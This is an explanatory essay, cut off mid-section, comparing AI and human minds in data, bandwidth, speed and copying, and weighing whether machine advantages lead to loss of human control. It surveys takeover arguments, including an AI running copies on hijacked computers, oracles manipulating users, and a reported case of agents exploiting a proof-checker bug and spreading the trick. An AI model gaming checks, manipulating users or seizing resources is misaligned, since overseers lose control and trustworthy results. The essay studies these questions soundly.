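# AI and human minds compared: data, bandwidth, speed, and what an advantage means for control

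## What is being compared, and in what units

People have compared artificial and human minds for about as long as there have been computers, asking what each can do, how fast, and from how much experience. Since language models began to write, program and prove theorems, people have also asked whether machines that outdo them will end up deciding things for them. A pocket calculator shows that a machine can outdo people at a task without controlling anything. Until the 1960s, NASA employed people, under the job title "computer", to do the calculations for its space missions. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman observe in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that a $10 calculator now instantly does arithmetic beyond the ability of anyone on earth. Its owner still chooses the calculations and decides what to do with the answers.

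### Three claims that people run together

A calculator is better than a person at one thing, arithmetic. Such claims are usually easy to check, and nobody disputes that machines outperform people at arithmetic, chess and many other activities.

General ability is a much larger claim than superhuman performance in one domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at roughly the level of a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses these definitions. It does not count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as ASI because each is superhuman in a single domain. An earlier DeepMind scheme, "Levels of AGI", also separates depth of performance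 from breadth. The version of its table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts calculator software at Level 0, "no AI", and places AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish at the top level for performance but in the narrow column.

Control is the power to decide what happens to oneself, to others and to shared resources over time. It differs from both skill at a task and the ability to work unsupervised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that "Levels of AGI" grades autonomy on its own axis. Even full autonomy over a task falls short of control. An autopilot can hold a course for ten hours without human input, but the airline chooses the destination and can scrap the aircraft. Control also doesn't require skill at the task, so the majority owner of an engineering firm need not know any engineering.

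So evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the next. A system could process a library in an afternoon and still plan badly. A system that matched the average adult at everything would not, for that reason alone, have more power than the average adult, who has little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their account, loss of control would take two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control, and people could block either one.

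General ability is also hard to measure, and there are two quite different ways to go about it. The theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single number, which Genewein and colleagues borrow as a loose guide. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle pose, V is the reward that the agent can expect on that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks therefore weigh more. No computer can work the sum out, so it gives no one a test to run, though it does express the idea that intelligence is a continuum with AGI and ASI as regions along it.

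*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, planning and self-restraint, problem solving, and social cognition. It would rank a system on each faculty against a sample of people who took the same tests. A system could then score above nearly everyone in memory and below the median in social cognition. An average would hide that weakness, which may determine whether the system can do a given job. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Ability scores don't measure these tendencies, which matter a good deal for control.

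### The units

Some everyday words mean different things when applied to machines and to people. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives "memory" as an example. We can say that a machine's memory is full, or that we will add more, but neither remark makes sense about a person. "Arithmetic calculation" means much the same for both. The units below are meant to do so too, though they do not entirely succeed.

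A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits, because halving eight three times leaves one. In general, identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Bandwidth is the rate, in bits per second, at which information enters or leaves a mind or machine.

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Barak and Edelman suppose that a worker reads or hears about ten pages a day, or roughly 5,000 tokens. If the tokens came from a vocabulary of 65,536, all equally likely, each would carry 16 bits and the day's pages would carry 80,000. The true figure is lower, since a reader can often guess the next word. Phone photographs of the same ten pages, at one megabyte each, would take up 80 million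 bits, though a reader would learn the same thing from them. This thousandfold difference comes only from the choice of what to count, and anyone who quotes a bandwidth for the eye, for speech or for a data cable has made a similar choice.

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that hold what it has learned. In training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. In ordinary use the weights don't change, though the model can still use the text it has just received, which researchers call in-context learning. In people, learning and use aren't separated in this way, and a surgeon keeps learning while she operates.

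Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. At 5,000 tokens a day, a worker gets through about 2 million a year. Barak and Edelman expected future systems to train on about a trillion tokens, which would take that worker 500,000 years to read. (The figure printed in their essay, 5 million years, has an extra zero.) Genewein and colleagues mention text collections of three trillion tokens. By this measure, machines learn very inefficiently. But Narayanan and Kapoor remark in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that in-context learning, which a model does in use rather than in training, is already sample-efficient, though only for a limited set of tasks.

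One therefore has to decide whether to compare learners or the results of learning. Genewein and colleagues make this point about an idealised learning algorithm, which they say should be compared with a network design and its training procedure together, not with a finished model. Similarly, an adult sitting an exam corresponds roughly to the finished model. A child learning a first language corresponds to the training run, though only very roughly, since a child does not start blank. Comparing the child's few years of speech with the finished model's quick answers therefore compares learning on one side with performance on the other.

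Speed also comes in two kinds. Serial speed is how fast a chain of steps runs when each step needs the result of the one before. Parallel capacity is how many such chains can run at once. Running a million copies of a model multiplies parallel capacity by a million but leaves serial speed unchanged. The copies can check a million contracts in the time one copy takes to check one, but they help far less with a job whose steps must come in order. If a fraction s of a job must be done in sequence and the rest can be split evenly among n copies, the job takes s + (1 − s)/n of the original time. When s is one tenth, even a million copies do the job slightly less than ten times as fast as one.

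Identical copies of a model can also pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights, which is called weight sharing, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they still want testers to record it for every task. A program that fixes a bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. Speed is different from a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes to do a job that takes a skilled person ten hours.

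### Who stands on each side

Whether an AI is "better than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), "Levels of AGI" defines its "competent" level as performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The next two levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top level requires performance beyond that of any person. Burnell and colleagues would instead sample from all adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The choice of group can change the result, since a program that translates Finnish into English passably will beat the median adult, who knows no Finnish, but may still do worse than the median translator.

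The definition of the machine is just as flexible. Companies sell models along with search tools, code interpreters and instructions, and Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole package, since that is what people will use. They acknowledge that crediting the package's score to the model is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Genewein and colleagues add that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If that counts as one machine, it seems odd to compare it with one unaided person.

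In chess, whether the machine was stronger once depended on whether the human could consult an engine. By the mid-2000s the best engines were beating the best players. But some tournaments, called "advanced chess", let players consult engines, and Barak and Edelman recall that in the 1990s and 2000s these human-engine teams consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing itself, and the jump in engine strength that came with it, presumably because the human partner had nothing left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that result for chess, where speed matters so much, but expect few real-world tasks to go the same way.

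Barak and Edelman apply the idea to power. They distinguish short-term AI, which produces work that others can judge on its own merits (a piece of software, a bridge design), from long-term AI, which pursues plans over years. They argue that long-term AI should be compared with people who have short-term AI. Their example is two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI. This is a fairer comparison than one between an unaided person and an AI, provided that the executive's AI tools keep serving the executive. Their argument depends on that condition, which critics doubt will hold.

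An organisation or a whole species is an even stronger opponent. Humanity's achievements depend on cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that improve over generations beyond what one person could invent. In Barak and Edelman's example, Newton had more to build on than Archimedes because he lived later, and he was not necessarily cleverer. An isolated person is therefore a poor stand-in for humanity. It is also odd to call a model isolated, since its weights draw on the writing of millions of people.

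Genewein and colleagues note that what people can do depends on their tools, and that in the extreme case people could match an ASI at anything by first building one. Their definition therefore fixes the tools. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. A system could pass that test and still lose to people equipped with the AI of 2026. "ASI has arrived" and "people with AI still beat AI alone" could then both be true, and two people who never state their units might argue about these claims for years. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which adding a large group of people to the system makes virtually no difference to its performance, as already appears to be the case in chess. They set this definition aside, partly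 because the bar may be far higher and partly because someone still has to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

### Three views of what follows

One view is that machines' combined advantages would eventually let them dominate people. Speed, copying and shared learning all grow with computing power while brains stay the same, so the gap would widen until people could no longer keep control of important decisions.

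Another view is that human minds have strengths machines lack. People learn some things from very little data and act reliably in the physical world, and those who hold this view doubt that more text or faster chips will give machines the same abilities.

The remaining view is that greater ability does not necessarily bring control. People who use capable machines as tools within institutions they already run may keep making the decisions, even where the machines are better at most of the work.

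The last two do not stand or fall together. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass present human performance in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and still doubt that it will take over. Much of the disagreement comes down to questions on which evidence exists:

- How large are the gaps in speed and bandwidth once both sides count the same kind of bit?
- How much data does a machine need to learn what a person learns, and does the difference matter if copies can share the result?
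- What do present systems do better than people, and where do they still fail?
- Do other species, with their own mixtures of cleverness and weakness, show that individual intelligence put humans where they are?
- By what steps does ability become control, and who or what can interrupt them?

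## The case that machine advantages add up to dominance

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who gave this view its best-known form, wrote in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. If so, machines with much better brains might take that position from us. His 2014 book of the same name describes three ways a mind could be better than ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, summarises them.

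A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and it might cope by being tiny or living in a simulation. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and adding minds or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, just as people can do work that other animals can't.

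These three would be good at different things at first. In Bostrom's terms, they differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could use its extra thinking time to design a better one. A machine would then need a lead in only one respect to end up ahead in all three. How long this would take matters a good deal, because people would have that time to respond.

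Making a mind faster probably helps more than adding more minds. The reading-group post gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner. The post suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, except possibly where the group benefits from the different knowledge and approaches its members often have.

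### Why machines could get there and brains could not

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed reasons why a mind running on a computer might outdo people. (An upload is a hypothetical human mind moved into software.) He begins with hardware. A computer's owner can install faster chips or more of them, which nobody can do for a human brain. Even a 10% lead in speed gives a mind more than an extra month of thinking every year. More parallel hardware may not make a mind faster, but it could let it follow more trains of thought at once.

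A digital mind could also improve itself by rewriting its own methods, testing the changes on thousands of copies of itself and deleting the copies that got worse. It could build new mental modules, such as a "codic cortex" that would handle computer code as the visual cortex handles shapes and colours. An upload could avoid fatigue by going back to a copy made when it was fresh.

The first cooperative advantage Sotala describes is how quickly machine workers can be produced. A child takes two or three decades to become a productive worker, while another copy of a program is ready as soon as there is hardware to run it. Copies that share a single goal would also avoid a problem of large human groups, where each member benefits from the common result whether or not he helps, and so has a reason to leave the work to others. Finally, people have handicaps that a machine might lack. For example,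 when asked how much a company will grow in five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far.

Sotala acknowledges that speed depends on better hardware, copying on having enough of it, and nearly everything else on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Present systems meet only half of that last condition, because engineers can change any weight in a neural network but usually can't say what it does. Self-editing has therefore been a weaker advantage so far than his 2012 list suggests, while copying works as he described.

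Genewein and colleagues concentrate on six advantages that grow with computing power. They expect "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, to grow about tenfold a year. In recent years, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys has grown 1.5-fold annually, spending has grown 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold. They multiply these rates to get about 11, then round down. Ten more years at the tenfold rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, though they stress how uncertain each of the three rates is.

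The six advantages grow in somewhat different ways:

- Input and output speed grows because more processors can read and write more text at once. A language model can already take in several books in seconds. In the physical world it would also need suitable sensors and motors.
- Internal processing speed grows when chips run one chain of steps faster or run more chains side by side. Returns may diminish, but a brain has neither option.
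- Memory grows with every chip that someone adds, whereas people can hold only about four or five items in mind at a time, by Bostrom's count.
- Substrate independence means that the same program runs on any sufficiently powerful computer. It doesn't grow by itself, but it lets an AI move to better hardware as soon as someone builds it.
- Lossless replication grows in proportion to hardware: twice the chips can run twice the copies, each with everything that the original remembers. Backups come with it.
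- Sharing of experience grows with the number of copies, since each further copy can collect experience that the others can use.

Falling costs make the copies more important. Suppose the cost of the computing needed for a given AI task falls by a factor of four every year, which Genewein and colleagues consider conservative. A task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

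### How copies pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the best-known argument about shared experience. Neural networks share weights in many ways, and in *Can the brain do weight-sharing?* he describes sharing between copies of a model on different hardware as the most significant.

The same weights give the same results on any digital chip. A company can therefore put exact copies of one model on thousands of machines. Each copy works through different data, and the training program calculates how that copy's weights should change to reduce its errors. The program then averages the proposed changes and applies the average to every copy. For n copies and a single weight w,

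new w = old w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

where each Δ is the change that one copy's data suggests. Say that a weight stands at 0.50 in three copies. The first copy's data suggests raising it by 0.06, the second's by 0.03, and the third's suggests leaving it alone. The average is 0.03, so all three copies move to 0.53. The program does this for every weight, then hands out new data and starts again. The copies stay identical throughout, and each has learned something from data that only the others saw. In the simplest kind of training, with equal shares of data, the average is exactly the change that one copy would have made after seeing all of it.

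Brains can't copy what they have learned directly into one another. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) explains why with an imaginary analog computer that learns by exploiting the quirks of its own components. What it learns is useless in a machine with different quirks, so the knowledge dies with the hardware, and he calls such computation "mortal". A younger machine can learn to mimic the older one's outputs, but this is slow and difficult. Likewise, a surgeon can't give a student her synapses, which wouldn't work in another brain, so she has to explain and demonstrate for years.

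In December 2022 the technology news site Synced reported Hinton's proposal that engineers save resources by building "mortal" computers, which give up the separation of hardware and software. Such analog hardware could use less energy, but a mind running on it could not be copied exactly. By October 2023, when Hinton spoke in Toronto, his emphasis had moved to whether digital intelligences might prove superior and seek to dominate.

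Companies use this mechanism whenever they train a large model on many machines. But averaging makes sense only between copies that have the same design and nearly the same weights, so two rival companies can't merge their models this way. Bostrom notes a similar limit in the book chapter that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. He imagines a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knows what any of them learned in the past hour, but adds that this requires a standard format for memories.

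Copies of a model do not pool what they learn from hour to hour today, because the model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Developers can train a later version on records of the copies' conversations with users, and copies can leave each other notes, which is closer to how people share knowledge. Learning from records can mislead, however, because, as Genewein and colleagues note, a learner who only watches someone else's decisions may get cause and effect wrong.

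### From advantages to loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the most drastic conclusion from these advantages in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that physics permits machine geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. It compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an estimate of what is possible, not as a forecast.

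They then argue that strong superiority in just one or two of these respects might be decisive, because groups of people have often turned modest leads in science, technology and planning into dominance over other groups. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. Small advantages also compound quickly, and AI's advantages seem unlikely to be small.

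The conquistadors are a complicated example of technological advantage leading to dominance, because they also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population they were fighting. Better technology clearly helped them, but it is much harder to show that it would have been enough on its own. They also wanted gold and land, had ships and money behind them, and mostly acted together. The argument about AI likewise needs premises about goals, resources and coordination, none of which follows from fast hardware.

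The premise about goals is the easiest to overlook. A commentary on Sotala's paper from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lays out the argument in three premises: if something vastly more powerful than us has goals that undermine ours, we are probably doomed; advanced AI will probably be vastly more powerful than us; and it will probably have such goals. Speed and copying support only the claim about power. Sotala bases the claim about goals partly on earlier work by Yudkowsky, who argued that human preferences are so complex that only a narrow range of goals would lead to results we'd like.

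Proponents add that conflict could arise even from harmless goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and computers, and a system that is switched off can't reach its goal at all. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Genewein and colleagues say that theorists have found designs that would accept correction or be indifferent to interruption, but that nobody has yet turned these into practical guarantees for the largest models. They also discuss "oracles", which only answer questions but aren't automatically safe. An oracle that aims only to predict well would do better if its users asked questions with predictable answers, so it has some incentive to manipulate them into asking such questions.

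Sotala treats access to resources as separate from intelligence. He defines "optimisation power" as a mind's overall ability to achieve its goals, including what it owns and who its allies are. A digital mind might earn money, work through a front company or break into other people's computers. He estimated that a mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked computers. This assumed that it controlled as many machines as the largest network of hijacked computers then on record, that home computers became a hundred times faster, and that one mind needed 10¹³ operations a second. Today's largest models are poorly suited to this plan because they run on specialised chips with very fast connections between them, and home computers have neither. An AI that needed those chips would have to get them from someone or already be running on them.

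One premise is that copies of an AI would coordinate better than people do. Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the quarrels and divided loyalties that make human organisations inefficient. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would remove the need for layers of managers. The IEET commentary questions whether copies would cooperate this well, since some self-interest might be useful to any intelligent machine and even ants don't cooperate perfectly.

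Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, but several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. So agents can spread a forbidden method among themselves without being told to, and they can also disagree about using it. One would not expect either result from a perfectly unified clan, although a group deliberately trained for unity might behave differently.

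### Which advantages multiply each other

Proponents often say that the advantages compound, which is partly true. Two advantages multiply when each improves the result regardless of the other. Sotala cites a production-planning problem on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, and the two multiplied because a better algorithm saves steps on any computer.

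Most of the six advantages on Genewein and colleagues' list are ways of using the same computing power. A data centre can run more copies of a model, let each copy think longer or give each one more to read, but a chip doing one of these jobs can't do another at the same time. Treating the six as separate multipliers would count the same chips several times. All six grow when the data centre grows, which is a stronger and simpler claim than saying they multiply each other.

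Copying and sharing reinforce each other. If a thousand copies each learn one new thing and share it, each ends up knowing a thousand new things instead of one, which helps when a problem requires someone to combine many pieces of knowledge. The group has still discovered only a thousand things, however. Sharing spreads discoveries and saves copies from repeating each other's work, but it doesn't make any one discovery come sooner.

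Speed and copying both stop helping when the job has to wait for the outside world. Suppose a chemist's project needs 70 days of thinking and 30 days for reactions to run. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the 70 days to under two hours, but the project still takes about 30 days, so it finishes only a little over three times faster. A million copies can't improve on that unless they find a way to need fewer reactions. They might, since better hypotheses save experiments and simulations can replace some of them, though Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate weather, organisms or whole economies precisely enough.

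The same delays affect recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build still better AI. Proponents care most about this kind of compounding because it could make growth speed up over time. The rising number of researchers needed to sustain progress could work against it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that, at tenfold growth a year, a little over a year would be enough to run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost. That is a good reply for the thinking part of research, but factories still take time to build, and experiments grow larger as a field matures.

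Two of the advantages also conflict. Identical copies cooperate easily because they want the same things and see problems in the same way, but seeing problems in the same way probably also makes them miss the same things. Human groups gain from dividing up the work and from having members with different specialities. Genewein and colleagues say that present AI groups gain mostly from dividing up the work, and that nobody knows how far a group of near-identical models can gain the benefits of different specialities. Developers could train specialists, but the specialists' weights would drift apart, which would make sharing somewhat harder.

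All the learning advantages depend on good feedback. If the training score is flawed, averaging spreads the resulting bad habits to every copy as efficiently as it spreads good ones. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of reliable tests for superhuman ability the "evaluation problem", and expect that without such tests self-improvement might stall or degenerate. They cite incidents in 2026, reported by Hugging Face and the testing organisation METR, as examples of what happens when groups of agents with a lot of computing power optimise hard for an imperfect automatic score.

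### What proponents concede

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, but they also write that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Signals can't travel faster than light, computation takes energy, and moving matter takes both time and energy. Measurements have limited precision, so some things will remain unpredictable for any mind. Some mathematical problems also take impossibly long to solve exactly, and no program can solve certain others in general.

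These limits are less reassuring than they look, because proponents need only show that AI could have a large lead over people, and it could have one while falling far short of perfection. There are too many possible chess games for any computer ever to play provably perfect chess, yet chess programs beat every human player. Genewein and colleagues admit that we can't tell from the known limits whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

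The practical obstacles are more likely to matter soon. Developers may run out of good data, or further growth, including the electricity for it, may cost more than AI earns. Moving data between chips may take so much time that extra chips add little. Models that learn from human writing may also stay within human concepts, and so be very fast and well-read but unable to invent ideas as new as Newton's. Genewein and colleagues list a possible way around each obstacle but leave open how much any of the obstacles will slow progress.

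Sotala thinks debates have given too much attention to the "hard takeoff", in which a machine becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours. He still considers it possible and worth preparing for, but he thinks AI that developed over years or decades could be dangerous too. Digital minds might stay fairly weak for a long time, or keep each other in check, until better hardware or software changed that.

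Genewein and colleagues also include a deliberate slowdown among their bottlenecks, and think a serious accident or a public backlash could bring it about. They doubt it would be easy to sustain, because companies and states that held back would fear losing ground to those that didn't.

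## The case that human minds have strengths machines lack

Critics of the case for machine dominance point to things people do well that machines haven't clearly gained from more computing power, such as learning an unfamiliar skill from a little practice. The case they dispute rests on advantages that grow with computing power.

### Having a skill and being able to learn one

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Imagine two systems that start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that nobody told them about in advance. For Chollet, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Leaving out some weighting, his formula takes the tasks on which a system reaches a required level of skill and averages

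generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is what it picks up in practice. The less the practice resembles the test, the higher the generalisation difficulty. Suppose two learners each start with priors worth 1 unit and reach the same skill at the same task, but one needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 9. Their totals are 2 and 10, so the first learner scores five times higher.

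A large amount of trained skill is weak evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can tell that a strong human player used some general ability to learn it. We can't tell this about a chess program, because its developers can give it skill without any general ability. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or give it more examples. Chollet describes a program that stores past situations in a game along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the move. With unlimited examples this program could master any video game, yet it would be no better at generalising than when it started.

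Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably. In Chollet's terms, the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the finished network is a "skill program", a frozen version of what the system could do at that point.

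Chollet thinks people are born with some knowledge, and he lists four kinds: expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. But he thinks evolution could write only a limited amount into our genes, since it passes on information slowly and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. If so, that weakens the objection that people only look efficient because evolution did most of their learning for them. He also thinks people are bad at some tasks. They easily find near-shortest routes through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route.

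Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as questions and answers, accepts learning efficiency as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we mean by the word. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Chollet himself says other definitions may be valid.

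The practical objection seems more serious. Knowing that a machine's developers gave it its skill by training it on data doesn't help a translator who loses work to it, and a machine with enough stored skills might rarely face a task that was new to it. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a particular task done. His definition matters most in situations the developers didn't foresee, and a system that acted in the world for years would keep encountering them.

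Models have also become more like learners since 2019. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) survey work on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. They credit much of the progress to systems that adapt while working on a puzzle by trying, checking and revising answers. They still doubt that these systems learn as efficiently as humans, because the winners of a 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples.

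Chollet accepts that deep learning might one day generalise more strongly. A system would have to show this by learning tasks that were new to both it and its developers, rather than by winning at another known game. It could use only about as much prior knowledge and practice as people need.

### What people bring to a new problem

Chollet's definition explains little about how people learn so efficiently. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, propose five ingredients: intuitive physics, intuitive psychology, causal models, composition of known parts, and learning to learn. All five help a person make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, a task that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once suggested as a test for machines.

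She knows from intuitive physics that the cup has to stand upright under the spout. She uses intuitive psychology to guess that the owner keeps the coffee near the machine, since most people would want it there. She has a causal model of the machine, so when no water comes out she checks the tank instead of pressing the button again. She understands the machine as a combination of familiar parts, a lever like the one at her office and a drawer like the one in her old machine. Because she has worked out several coffee machines before, she has learned how to learn them, so this one takes her a minute.

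Lake and colleagues contrast this with pattern recognition. A system that has learned only which things tend to go together might recognise a kitchen but couldn't explain why there was no coffee. They also discuss Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. A person who knows the game can try for the lowest score as soon as someone suggests it, whereas a network that has learned only which moves lead to high scores needs retraining.

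The usual reply is that machines can learn these ingredients, so engineers needn't build them in. Lake himself provided some evidence for this in 2023, when he and Marco Baroni trained a standard kind of neural network on a long series of small tasks with invented words. The network then combined new words about as systematically as people did. People also often write about causes, motives and physical events, so learning these ideas helps a model predict text.

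Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, are more sceptical of language models. They cite studies from 2022 and 2024 that found the models had only a limited ability to learn symbols and rules, and they think the models mostly match patterns from their training. They contrast this with how people play the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Adding discs multiplies the possible positions, but someone who knows the rules can still play.

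Those studies are now old. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical proofs that AI systems have produced since, some of which a computer can check step by step. A system probably could not produce these without combining known parts in new ways. Composition therefore looks like a weak example of a human advantage, and intuitive physics a stronger one.

Lake and colleagues make two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that a system needs five ingredients, such as a causal model, to learn new tasks from as few examples as people do. A system that learned from that few examples without one of the ingredients would disprove it. They also claim that engineers must go beyond their present methods, which would be false if an ordinary network acquired all five ingredients just by training on more data.

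### Thinking a lot and saying little

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, starts from how little of their thinking people can share. In *Living Together* (2017), he defines the embodiment factor as

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 car on bicycle wheels because it can compute far more than it can communicate. He estimates that a desktop computer does about 10 billion calculations per second and can send a billion bits per second, or about ten calculations per bit. For a person, he assumes a billion billion (10¹⁸) calculations per second, an estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain, and about 100 bits per second for talking or reading. That gives 10¹⁶, or ten million billion, calculations per bit.

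Lawrence, in *Narratives in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, also expresses the ratio as the time it would take to communicate everything computed in one second. A computer would need a couple of minutes. A person speaking at 160 words a minute, with 12 bits a word, conveys about 2,000 bits a minute and would need 15 billion years.

The figure for people is shaky. It assumes that a brain matches a Met Office supercomputer doing 16 billion billion calculations per second. But another set of his lecture notes, *The New World*, puts that machine's speed at 16 million billion, a thousand times lower, which would cut the answer to 15 million years. The gap between people and computers is very large with either figure.

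Lawrence argues that minds so cut off from each other have to choose carefully what to say. Each person keeps a model of the world and of other people, and uses it to fill in what others leave unsaid. He illustrates this with a scene that the screenwriter Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home and finds his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He knows that her mother has been seriously ill, so he starts making his partner's favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows what has happened. Very little information has passed between them, and it means so much only because each has a good model of the other.

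A model in this sense is an abstraction because it leaves out most of the real thing. Lawrence's view therefore implies that a narrow channel forces minds to form abstractions. Cohen and colleagues make that claim explicitly about a different channel, the limited capacity of the neurons inside one brain. They argue that such limits favour short codes that keep the structure of a situation and drop the detail. They point to neurons that respond to the pattern of a sequence, such as ABAB, whichever sounds or movements make it up.

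A narrow communication channel can't be enough by itself to produce physics or law, because other animals communicate even less than we do and have produced neither. Language models also have a fairly narrow output channel. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion calculations for each token it writes, and a token carries at most about 16 bits, so the model does over 10 billion calculations per bit. That is about a millionth of Lawrence's figure for a person, but about a billion times his figure for a computer.

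The best reply is that although people may have had to come up with ideas like "debt" and "gravity" because they could say so little to each other, a machine can learn those ideas from what they wrote, however much bandwidth it has.

One of Lawrence's examples is also less convincing now. According to *The New World*, a computer cannot understand the depth of the six-word novel "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". Current language models can explain the story, but their training data includes many human explanations of it, so this is weak evidence that they understand it. Lawrence has kept to his main point. The announcement of a February 2026 talk, in *Neil Lawrence's Talks*, describes his argument that limitations, not capabilities, define human intelligence.

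Researchers could test whether a narrow communication channel helps minds form concepts that apply to new problems by training groups of artificial agents that differ only in how much information their members can exchange. If the groups with wide channels formed concepts that worked just as well on new problems, the narrow channel would not explain much.

### Learning from the world and not only from text

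Lawrence also said in a talk, according to *Community Insights* from Founders at the University of Cambridge, that machines are integrated with other machines but isolated from the world, while people are integrated with the world but isolated from each other. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thinks isolation from the world is the main weakness of language models.

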